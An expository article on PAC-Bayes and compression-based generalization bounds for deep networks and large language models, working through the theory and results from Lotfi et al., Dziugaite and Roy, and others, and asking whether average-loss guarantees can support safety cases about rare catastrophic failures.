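# Generalization bounds for large language models and the problem of rare catastrophic behavior

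## What a generalization bound promises

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model does on new data than on the data at hand. Statisticians have proved such theorems since the early 1970s, but for a long time the theorems gave no useful numbers for large neural networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) computed the first bounds for language models that beat random guessing. Such guarantees are of interest to anyone who worries about what these models might do, but their usefulness depends on exactly what they guarantee.

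### Risk, empirical risk and the sample

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To score it, one takes the probability that it gave to the token that really came next and computes the negative base-2 logarithm. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/1024 costs ten. The average over the k tokens of a document X is the loss that researchers call bits per dimension, or BPD:

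$$\mathrm{BPD}(h,X)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log_2\frac{1}{p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

Here h is the model and $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the i-th.

Suppose that documents are drawn from a probability distribution. The *risk* of the model is its expected loss on a document from that distribution. We can't compute the risk directly because we don't know the distribution, but we can compute the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the m documents in the sample. Generalization theory is about the gap between the two.

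Generalizing from the sample to the distribution requires assuming that the documents in the sample and those still to come are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Tokens within a document depend heavily on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues count each whole document as one data point. They also point out that independence depends on how the sample is drawn, not on its contents. One can draw independently from a collection of near-identical documents. A sample can therefore meet the theorem's condition and still contain no example of the situation one cares about.

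### Reading one bound aloud

The bound from which Lotfi and colleagues start is short:

$$\text{risk of } h \;\le\; \text{empirical risk of } h \;+\; \Delta\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}}$$

The formula means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the m documents, the model's expected loss on a fresh document from the same source is at most its average loss on those m documents plus a margin. Δ is the width of the interval in which the loss can fall. (Raw BPD has no upper limit, so the researchers mix a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions to give it one.) P is the *prior*, a weighting of all the possible models, fixed before looking at the sample. It need not express anyone's belief. The margin is wider when the prior gives less weight to the model that training produces. The language-model bounds put most of the weight on models with short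 descriptions, which is why compression matters to these bounds.

Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1, as an error rate is, the sample size is 10,000, and δ = 0.05. If there was only one candidate model before the sample was drawn, then P(h) = 1 and the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. If training picks the model from 2^1,000 candidates of equal weight, the margin is about 19 points. With 2^30,000 candidates, the margin is over 100 points, so the theorem is still true but gives no information, since no error rate exceeds 100 percent.

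Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it is no better than what random guessing achieves. Guessing uniformly among V tokens gives a loss of log₂ V bits per token and gets the next token wrong with probability 1 − 1/V. For the vocabulary that Lotfi and colleagues used, that loss is 15.62 bits, so an upper bound on BPD above 15.62 is vacuous. A vacuous bound means that the proof technique failed to establish anything about the model, which may still be excellent.

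The confidence parameter δ concerns the draw of the sample. If we repeated the whole exercise many times with δ = 0.05, each time drawing fresh documents, training a model and computing the right-hand side, the inequality would fail in at most about one repetition in twenty. The "95 percent" refers only to how often the inequality holds across these repetitions, not to the probability that the model behaves well on a given input or the share of its outputs that are fine. A model can satisfy the inequality and still go wrong on one specific input every time, because the left-hand side is an average over the whole distribution and a single improbable input barely changes it. High confidence is also easy to get, which is a reason not to read too much into it. In the one-candidate example, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million only widens the margin from 1.2 points to 2.6.

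Bounds also differ in what the left-hand side averages over. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) count every token as a data point, which makes the sample far larger and the margin smaller. This also changes what the theorem limits, which is now the expected loss on the next token, averaged over the contexts already in the training data, with only the next token drawn afresh. They acknowledge that the bound does not extend to new contexts. They argue that the quantity is still informative because many different tokens could follow most contexts. That seems fair for judging language modeling in general, but the restriction to training contexts is serious when the question is about unfamiliar inputs.

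### Why classical bounds fail for deep networks

Suppose a model is chosen before the sample is drawn, and its loss lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²). This bound doesn't directly apply to a trained model, because training uses the sample to choose the model and may choose one that happens to do well on exactly these examples. The classical solution is *uniform convergence*, which requires the gap between risk and empirical risk to be small for every model in the class at once, so that it is small for whichever model training picks. With N models in the class, the probability that at least one has a gap above ε is at most N times Hoeffding's bound for a single model.

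The margin grows with the size of the class, and for neural networks the class is huge. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter in a textbook on deep learning theory, considers a network with k parameters, each stored as an 8-bit integer. There are up to 2^(8k) such networks. For a class of that size, the formula above gives a margin below 100 percentage points only when there are more than about 2.8 training examples per parameter, and modern networks often have fewer than one.

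Theorists also use finer measures of a class than the number of models in it. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models in the class can label in every possible way. It does not help much here, because for neural networks it is typically at least as large as the number of parameters. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gives an example from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, where 72 units in the first hidden layer are enough to make such a bound vacuous. Each image has 784 pixels, so 72 units require more than 56,000 weights, roughly the number of training images.

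This argument may count networks that training would never produce. Perhaps gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, only reaches a small, well-behaved part of the class, and a bound for that part would be enough. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained the usual networks with the same settings as before. There was no relationship between images and labels to learn, since a picture of a frog was as likely to be labeled "truck" as anything else.

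The networks fitted the random labels anyway. The table gives accuracies in percent for runs without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting. All four networks reached 100 percent training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
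| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 percent training accuracy on random labels, even though nobody had tuned the settings for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the images with pure noise, and the networks still fitted the training data. Regularizers such as weight decay did not explain why networks generalized when trained on true labels but not on random ones. Switching them off lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.05 to 85.75 percent, and most networks could still fit random labels with them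 on, although AlexNet with weight decay could not.

A bound that depends only on the network and the training procedure has to hold for the random labels as well as the true ones. With random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of 90 points between training and test accuracy, so the bound must be at least about 90 points. With true labels the gap was 14 points, and a bound that is the same for both runs can't explain the smaller gap. The part of the class that training reaches is also evidently not small.

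*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) goes further by considering only the models that training actually produces from typical samples of one fixed distribution, all with test error below some small ε. In its examples, which include a wide two-layer network, each trained model misclassifies every example in an altered copy of its own training set. That copy is as likely to be drawn as the original, so even the tightest uniform bound on the gap between training and test error for these models is no better than 1 − ε. The result applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and the paper leaves open the possibility that uniform convergence might work for training with explicit regularization.

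The classical theorems are still true, but deep networks do not satisfy their conditions, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. A guarantee that holds for every distribution requires a small class, but a large class can still generalize well on the distributions that actually occur. Proving that it does requires a bound that takes account of the particular model that training found.

### What researchers want bounds for

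If an engineer only wants to know how well a finished model does on new data, it is easier to hold some data back during training and test the model on it afterwards. *Basics of generalization theory* acknowledges this. The held-out estimate is also usually far tighter. On a two-class version of MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds on the error rate of between 16 and 22 percent for networks whose weights they randomly perturbed at every use. Bounds from held-out data put the error at around 3 percent.

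Yet the looser figure mattered more, because it tested an explanation. They hypothesized that gradient descent succeeds when it lands in a large region of weight settings that all do nearly as well. If so, a bound that is tighter for such regions should be non-vacuous for networks trained in the ordinary way, and it was. They acknowledge that this demonstrates some generalization but does not account for all of it. Many other explanations have achieved less. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that recent accounts call the trained model "simple" in one sense or another without a theorem linking that simplicity to generalization. Bounds based on description length do supply a theorem, although which descriptions count as short depends on a code that someone must choose in advance.

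Researchers also want bounds so that they can certify performance. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) do this for judges, which are models that classify another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. Labelled safety data are scarce, and holding some out for testing leaves less for training. Their kind of bound lets the same examples serve for both training and certification. The certificate limits the judge's expected loss over pairs of prompts and responses, provided that the generating model's weights, sampling method, system prompt and distribution of prompts stay fixed. A change that alters the distribution of those pairs requires a new certificate.

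A generalization bound used for certification would serve as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each premise, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its numerical guarantee is attractive, but it covers average loss, and the worst outcomes may come from *rare failures*, harmful outputs or actions whose probability per use is far below what ordinary testing can measure. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in ten million uses. A test of 10,000 uses would almost certainly miss it, but a billion uses would produce about a hundred instances. The average error rate would look the same whether or not the model had this failure. It is unclear whether a theorem about average loss can become a premise about catastrophe, and what one would have to add to it.

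## How a short description yields a bound

Uniform convergence gives every model in the class the same margin, which is far too wide for neural networks. The bounds that work for large networks vary the margin by model, giving a narrow one to a model that has a short description in a code fixed before anyone sees the data.

### Sharing out the failure probability

Start with a single model h, chosen before anyone draws the sample, and write R(h) for its risk and R̂(h) for its empirical risk on m independent documents. For a loss in an interval of width Δ and any t > 0, Hoeffding's inequality takes this form:

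$$\Pr\big[R(h)\ge \hat R(h)+t\big]\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{2mt^2}{\Delta^2}\right)$$

Now take a countable set of models, each with a prior weight P(h), where the weights add up to at most 1. We are willing to be wrong with total probability δ. The classical argument splits δ equally among the models. Here model h gets the share P(h)·δ instead, so we set the right-hand side above equal to P(h)·δ and solve for the margin:

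$$t(h)=\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

By the union bound, the probability that at least one model exceeds its own margin is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + t(h) at the same time. Lotfi and colleagues start from this bound. It holds for whichever model training picks, regardless of how training picks it.

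The proof requires only that the prior's weights add up to at most 1 and don't depend on the sample. The theorem still holds with a badly chosen prior, but the margin is wider. The restriction to a countable set excludes no networks in practice. As Lotfi and colleagues point out, a computer stores a network's weights to finite precision, so a given architecture has only finitely many possible networks.

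### From bits to prior weights

Each halving of P(h) adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the numerator under the root, so it is natural to measure prior weight in bits.

Suppose every model has a binary codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another. Such a code is called prefix-free. Kraft's inequality is the fact that the lengths ℓ(h) of the codewords then satisfy

$$\sum_h 2^{-\ell(h)}\le 1$$

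To see why, suppose we flip a fair coin forever and write down the results as zeros and ones. The chance that the sequence begins with a particular codeword of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). Since no codeword is the beginning of another, the sequence can begin with at most one of them, so the chances add up to at most 1. The proof requires the same of a prior, so we can set P(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)), and ln 1/P(h) becomes ℓ(h)·ln 2.

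Papers on these bounds usually start from a more abstract prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, which gives model h a weight proportional to 2^(−K(h)). K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. An upper limit on K(h) is enough for the bound, which matters because no algorithm can compute K(h) in general. Any description that a fixed decoder can turn back into the model is at least as long as the shortest one, so a poor compressor makes the bound looser but still valid.

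An ordinary compressed file is not a prefix-free codeword, because one file can be the beginning of another. Putting the file's length in front of it, in a code that marks its own end, solves this. In the version that Lotfi and colleagues use, a file of C bits contributes at most C·ln 2 + 2 ln C to the numerator. For a million-bit file, the second term is equivalent to about 40 bits. Lamb and colleagues use a more compact code for the length, called Elias δ, which reduces this to 28. The difference is negligible for a file of that size, but not for the descriptions of under a hundred bits that some of their safety classifiers need.

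The decoder has to be independent of the sample, and nothing in it counts toward the description length. It can contain the architecture, the decompression program and any random numbers generated from a seed chosen in advance. Anything chosen using the sample has to go into the description. For example, Lotfi and colleagues searched over 576 combinations of settings and kept the best. Recording which one they kept takes at most ten bits, which barely lengthens the description.

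The decoder must be written before training, so it can contain weights from earlier training on other data but not the weights that the new training produces. Including those would reduce the description to a single bit. Lamb and colleagues put an existing safety classifier into the decoder and count only the bits that describe how they changed it.

### What a model costs with eight million documents

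Suppose a model classifies documents, with a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so Δ = 1. Take a round 8 million documents and δ = 0.05. A model with a description of 1 million bits, or 125 kilobytes, has a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000{,}000\times 0.693+3.0}{16{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.21$$

The 3.0 comes from the confidence parameter and is too small to change the rounded result. If the model gets 10 percent of the sample wrong, its error rate on new documents is at most about 31 percent.

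By comparison, the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, has 124 million weights. Even with severe rounding, to one of four values (2 bits) per weight, its description is 248 million bits long. The margin is then about 3.3, or 330 percentage points. For the margin alone to stay below 1, the description would have to be shorter than about 23 million bits, less than a fifth of a bit per weight.

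Compressing an ordinarily trained network afterwards doesn't get there. When Lotfi and colleagues rounded and encoded GPT-2's weights without having restricted its training, the bounds were vacuous. What works is to look for a compressible network from the start. One draws a random starting point θ₀ and a random matrix A from a fixed seed, and writes the full vector of weights as

$$\theta=\theta_0+A\,w$$

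where w is a much shorter vector. Training only adjusts w, so only w needs describing. If w has 50,000 entries, each rounded to one of 11 levels, it takes at most about 173,000 bits. Arithmetic coding, which gives shorter codes to more frequent levels, shortens this further. With 8 million documents the margin is then under 9 points.

A shorter w lowers the complexity term but raises the empirical risk, because training can reach far fewer networks and the best of them fits the sample less well. The best bound comes from an intermediate length, which researchers find by trying several and adding a few bits to the description to account for the choice.

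### The PAC-Bayes theorem

The argument so far covers one exactly specified model at a time. More general bounds, called PAC-Bayes bounds, cover a distribution Q over models, and Q may depend on the sample. One can think of Q as a randomized model that draws new weights each time it is used. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayes" refers to the prior.

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, describes them as a generalization of the union bound. The price of choosing Q after seeing the data is its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior P, which measures how far Q has moved away from P:

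$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

A version due to Olivier Catoni goes as follows. Fix a number λ > 0 before seeing the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\frac{\lambda\Delta^2}{8m}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\lambda}$$

The proof begins with the step that underlies Hoeffding's inequality. For any fixed h, the expected value of exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h))) over samples is at most exp(λ²Δ²/8m). That remains true if we average over models drawn from the prior, because the prior doesn't depend on the sample. Next comes an identity due to Donsker and Varadhan, which implies that for every Q

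$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[R-\hat R\big]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\;\le\;\ln \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{\lambda(R-\hat R)}\big]$$

The right-hand side involves only the prior, so a bound on it holds for every Q at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, which gives such a bound. Rearranging gives the theorem.

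If Q puts all its weight on one model h, the averages over Q become R(h) and R̂(h), and the KL divergence becomes ln 1/P(h). The best λ for this model turns the last two terms into Δ√((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ)/2m), which is the compression bound. This second derivation has a small gap, because λ must be fixed in advance but the best λ depends on the model. David McAllester's version of the theorem has the square-root form without any λ, but replaces ln 1/δ with ln((2 + √(2m))/δ). With 8 million documents, this adds about 12 bits. The direct proof avoids this extra term because it sets a separate margin for each model.

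A distribution can take far fewer bits to specify than a single point. Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution, and Q is a narrower one with the same center. By the formula that Alquier gives for normal distributions, narrowing Q to half the prior's width takes about 0.46 bits per weight, while narrowing it to a thousandth of the width takes about 9.2. Shifting the center takes additional bits. A network whose weights can vary considerably without spoiling its predictions therefore has a small KL divergence, so the theorem gives tighter bounds for solutions that lie in large regions of good solutions. Specifying a weight's exact value would take infinitely many bits under such a prior, which is why compression bounds need a discrete set of models.

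### When the empirical risk is near zero

Because of the square root in these bounds, halving the margin requires four times as many documents. But Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the losses vary as much as their range permits. If a model is nearly always right, its losses hardly vary, and a bound that takes this into account can have a smaller margin.

The extreme case has a two-line proof. If a model has error rate p, the chance that it makes no mistake on m documents is (1 − p)^m, which is at most exp(−pm). Setting this equal to P(h)·δ and applying the union bound as before shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model with no errors on the sample satisfies

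$$R(h)\;\le\;\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}$$

There is no square root, so twice as many documents halve the bound.

The general version, from work by John Langford and Matthias Seeger, covers everything between this case and the ordinary one. It uses the KL divergence between two coins, one that comes up heads with probability q and one with probability p:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

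For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\big\|\,R(Q)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2m}}{\delta}}{m}$$

where R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the averages over Q. To get a bound on the risk, one computes the right-hand side, call it c, and searches numerically for the largest p with kl(R̂(Q) ‖ p) ≤ c. Since kl(q ‖ p) is always at least 2(q − p)², the result is never worse than R̂(Q) + √(c/2), the square-root form. At zero empirical risk it is 1 − e^(−c), which for small c is roughly c.

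With 8 million documents, δ = 0.05 and no errors on the sample, the two forms give these bounds on the error rate:

| Description length | Square-root form | Binary-KL form |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 2.1% | 0.09% |
| 100,000 bits | 6.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 bits | 21% | 8.3% |
| 10,000,000 bits | 66% | 58% |

The binary-KL form's advantage shrinks quickly as the model makes more mistakes. If the model with 1 million bits gets 30 percent of the sample wrong, the square-root form gives a bound of 50.8 percent and the binary-KL form gives 50.5. Low error rates matter most for rare failures, since even a 1 percent rate would be far too high.

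Lamb and colleagues use a formula that looks quite different, a generalized form of Catoni's bound:

$$R(Q)\le\inf_{\lambda>0}\frac{1}{1-e^{-\lambda/m}}\left[1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\hat R(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2m}}{\delta}}{m}\right)\right]$$

They show that minimizing it over λ gives exactly the same value as searching for p in the binary-KL form. One may choose λ after seeing the data because the inequality holds for all λ at once. For their safety classifiers, the square-root forms were looser by about 1.5 percentage points on average, which is small compared with the effect of compression.

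### A brief history: image classifiers

John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes theorems in the late 1990s. In 2001 Langford and Rich Caruana used one to compute non-vacuous bounds for neural networks with only two hidden units. They measured how far each weight could move without much affecting the training error. This method doesn't work for large networks, where most single weights have almost no effect on that error.

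Dziugaite and Roy revived the approach in 2017 for networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, trained on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They first trained each network in the ordinary way, then replaced each weight with a normal distribution centered on its trained value. The prior was also a normal distribution, centered on the random weights from which training had started. Finally, they used gradient descent again to adjust the centers and widths to minimize the bound.

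For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and 471,000 parameters, the KL divergence was 5,144, or about 7,400 bits, which is one bit for every 63 parameters. The randomized network got 2.8 percent of the training images wrong, and the bound on its error rate for new images was 16.1 percent. The square-root form would have given a bound of about 24.5 percent.

They also trained the 600-unit network on random labels. The KL divergence rose to 201,131, about 39 times its value with the true labels, and the bound was vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing that generalizes.

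Two years later, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) obtained bounds at the scale of ImageNet in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They compressed trained networks and used the compressed size in the complexity term, which made the connection to compression explicit. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) then trained networks in a random subspace, using the short vector w described above, and learned the rounding levels along with the weights. According to Lotfi and colleagues' later paper on language models, these bounds were the tightest available for modern convolutional networks.

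### The objection about compressed models

All of these bounds apply to a randomized or compressed network, not to the one people would normally use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) argues that the relationship between the original and modified models is generally uncontrolled, so a tight bound for one need not imply anything about the other.

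The difference can be large. Lotfi and colleagues print samples from a GPT-2-style model trained in compressed form, and much of the text is ungrammatical, while an ordinary model of the same kind writes reasonable sentences. A guarantee for the compressed model is therefore a poor explanation of why the ordinary one works. This is less of a problem for Dziugaite and Roy, because their original network stayed well inside the region that the randomized one covers, but they acknowledge that getting from randomized networks back to deterministic ones may require additional structure.

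For certification, Lamb and colleagues suggest deploying the compressed model itself, so that the certificate covers exactly the model people use. Compression bounds also hold for a single deterministic model, so the deployed model doesn't need added noise each time it runs. I think this solution works, but whoever deploys the model has to accept whatever performance it lost in compression.

The original model's error rate exceeds the compressed model's by at most the probability that the two give different answers. Someone who wants to keep the original can estimate this probability on fresh inputs without labels. Lamb and colleagues measure how compression changes the average loss, but they use the certification sample itself, so their figure is no guarantee for the original. Estimating disagreement on fresh inputs helps with average performance but much less with rare failures, since two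 models that agree on 99.99 percent of inputs may still disagree on the dangerous ones.

Others have tried to bound the original network directly, as in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019). Than and Phan use no compression at all. They divide the input space into regions and count the training examples in each. Their computable margin depends on these counts, the number of regions and a few chosen constants. They report non-vacuous bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters. For one large Vision Transformer with a validation error of 20 percent, the bound is 30 percent. They acknowledge that the margin does not shrink to zero with more data unless the number of regions also grows.

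A more serious problem is that the theorem is supposed to hold for any model trained on the sample, yet the margin doesn't depend on the model. The same margin would have to cover the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels, whose gap is about 95 points, but in the Vision Transformer's case the margin can be at most 30. Unless the theorem has a restriction missing from its statement, it is hard to see how it can be correct. I would not rely on these certificates until someone resolves this, and deploying the compressed model remains safer.

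## Bounds on the pretraining loss of language models

Language models learn to predict text in *pretraining*, the long first stage of their training. Three problems prevented researchers from obtaining compression bounds for this task. The log loss has no upper limit, but Hoeffding's inequality requires one. Tokens within a document depend on each other. The models are also much larger than the image classifiers that earlier bounds covered. Since 2023, researchers have worked around all three problems, and the best bounds have improved from slightly better than guessing to within about one bit of the loss a model achieves on its sample.

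### Whole documents and a heavily compressed model

If a model gives the actual next token a probability of zero, its loss on that token is infinite, and one such token makes the average infinite too. Lotfi and colleagues prevent this by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing over the V tokens of the vocabulary, which they call *prediction smoothing*:

$$p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i})=(1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})+\frac{\alpha}{V}$$

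Here $p_\theta$ is the trained model's probability and α is a number between 0 and 1. Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss on a token is at most log₂(V/α). No token's probability exceeds 1 − α + α/V, which also keeps the loss slightly above zero. The distance between these two limits is the width Δ that the bound needs:

$$\Delta=\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right)$$

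GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. With α = 0.1, Δ is 18.8 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token, because it never lowers a probability by more than a tenth. With α = 0.0001, the added loss is almost zero, but Δ rises to 28.9 bits and the margin widens in proportion. The best α is in between. Changing α doesn't require retraining, so the researchers tried eight values on each finished model and kept the best.

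To make the description short enough, they combined the random subspace method from image classification with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a method that other researchers had developed for fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. One of GPT-2 small's attention matrices has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 entries. A rank-4 update to it has only 6,144 adjustable numbers. Lotfi and colleagues start from random weights instead of pretrained ones, and they generate the entries of the thin matrices from a still shorter vector w:

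$$\theta=\theta_0+\mathrm{LoRA}(Pw)$$

P is a fixed random matrix, so again only w needs to be described. This method, called SubLoRA, changes only some of the attention weights and the final layer. Every other weight keeps its random starting value.

They trained GPT-2 small in this way on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. Measuring the loss on all of it would have taken three days on eight GPUs. They measured it on n = 10,000 randomly chosen documents instead, which took 45 minutes on one GPU, and added a second margin for the sampling error:

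$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{(1-s)\delta}}{2n}},\qquad s=\frac{n}{n+m}$$

With Δ = 18.8 and δ = 0.05 this comes to about 0.23 bits.

The table gives their bounds for GPT-2 small and the same models' loss on held-out text. Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable prediction is wrong.

| Training method | Bound on BPD | Held-out BPD | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
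| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 | 99.99% |

A loss of 12.12 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 4,450 for the actual next token, compared with 1 in 50,257 for uniform guessing. The ordinary GPT-2's held-out loss of 4.35 bits corresponds to about 1 in 20.

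This result is weak mainly because the SubLoRA model, which produces ungrammatical text, predicts poorly. Its held-out loss is 6.2 bits above the ordinary model's, because a model with so few adjustable numbers can't learn much. The bound is only 1.6 bits above that held-out loss, so the theorem accounts for little of the weakness.

In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, so that a model could only learn which words occur and which tend to occur together. The bound on top-1 error became vacuous, but the BPD bound did not. A model can therefore have a non-vacuous BPD bound without having learned any grammar.

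Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models get better bounds, which would contradict the idea that they merely memorize more. For four models with 354 to 849 million parameters, the BPD bounds were between 11.95 and 12.10, all slightly below GPT-2 small's 12.12. However, two of the four had worse bounds than GPT-2 small on top-1 error, and all four had slightly worse bounds on top-100 error (how often the actual token isn't among the model's 100 most likely). The researchers tried fewer settings for the larger models, so better bounds may exist, but differences this small are weak evidence of a trend. They acknowledge they don't know why larger models would be more compressible.

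The 2023 result proves that a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters can do better than guessing on documents it has not seen, but it does not extend to models that people would use in practice. The method also requires training each model from scratch in compressed form, and Lotfi and colleagues list bounds for models that are already trained as future work. They note that the bounds may not capture other properties of a model, such as its biases.

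### Counting tokens instead of documents

OpenWebText has about 8 million documents but more than a thousand times as many tokens. If each token counted as a data point, the complexity term for a given description would be about 33 times smaller. But Hoeffding's inequality requires independent data points, and neighboring tokens aren't independent. In their 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues use Kazuoki Azuma's inequality, which doesn't require independence.

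Suppose we read through the sample one token at a time, with a fixed model h. Before each token, the model has an expected loss, which is the average of its losses on all possible next tokens, weighted by their true probabilities in that context. Let Z_i be the expected loss minus the actual loss at step i. Given the earlier tokens, Z_i has mean zero, no matter how strongly the tokens depend on each other. The running total of the Z_i is called a *martingale*. Another example is a gambler's total winnings in a series of fair games, even if the gambler changes the stakes in response to earlier results.

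If the loss at step i lies in an interval of width Δ_i, Azuma's inequality gives

$$\Pr\left[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m Z_i>t\right]\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{2mt^2}{\hat\Delta^2}\right),\qquad \hat\Delta^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Delta_i^2$$

This has the same form as Hoeffding's inequality, except that m is now the number of tokens. Giving each model a share P(h)·δ of the failure probability, as before, yields the token-level bound:

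$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big]\;\le\;-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log_2 p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i})+\hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}$$

On the left-hand side, the lowercase $x_{<i}$ are the contexts in the sample, which stay fixed. Only the capital $X_i$ is random. To compute this quantity, one would draw a new next token at every position in the sample from the true distribution for that context, and average the model's losses on these new tokens. A new token never becomes part of a later context.

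For example, suppose the sample contains "The committee elected Maria as its chair". The bound accounts for how well the model would have predicted "treasurer" if it had appeared instead of "chair", but it doesn't account for a sentence outside the sample about some other committee.

This restriction could make the bound trivial. If each context determined the next token, a new draw would always give the token already in the sample, and the left-hand side would be zero for a model that had memorized the sample. Lotfi and colleagues therefore measured how uncertain the next token is, using LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, as a stand-in for the true distribution. They found that the next token is quite uncertain in many contexts, and that the average uncertainty is as high after 768 tokens of context as after 128. Memorizing the sample is therefore not enough to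 make the left-hand side small.

They also estimated the left-hand side of the bound for GPT-2 models of different sizes and compared it with the models' scores on standard language tasks. The correlation was 97.9 percent with accuracy and 99.1 percent with perplexity, another measure of predictive loss. But they tested only four sizes, and almost any quantity that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly with the scores, so I don't think these correlations tell us much about new contexts.

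The larger sample allows much longer descriptions, so extreme compression is no longer worthwhile. For GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, SubLoRA gives a token-level bound of 10.49 bits. Monarch matrices, which replace each weight matrix with a product of sparse matrices but leave many more numbers to adjust, lower the bound to 7.65. Simply rounding the weights of OpenAI's released GPT-2 small, which writes fluent text, gives a slightly better bound of 7.61. The bounds tighten further when the smoothing parameter α varies from token to token, so that the model smooths its predictions more in some contexts than in others.

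#### Models with up to 70 billion parameters

The same approach works for Meta's LLaMA models. Lotfi and colleagues took public versions whose weights other researchers had rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits each, and used the compressed file size as the description length. The sample was Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, scientific papers and other material. The theorem applies even though nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text the LLaMA models learned from.

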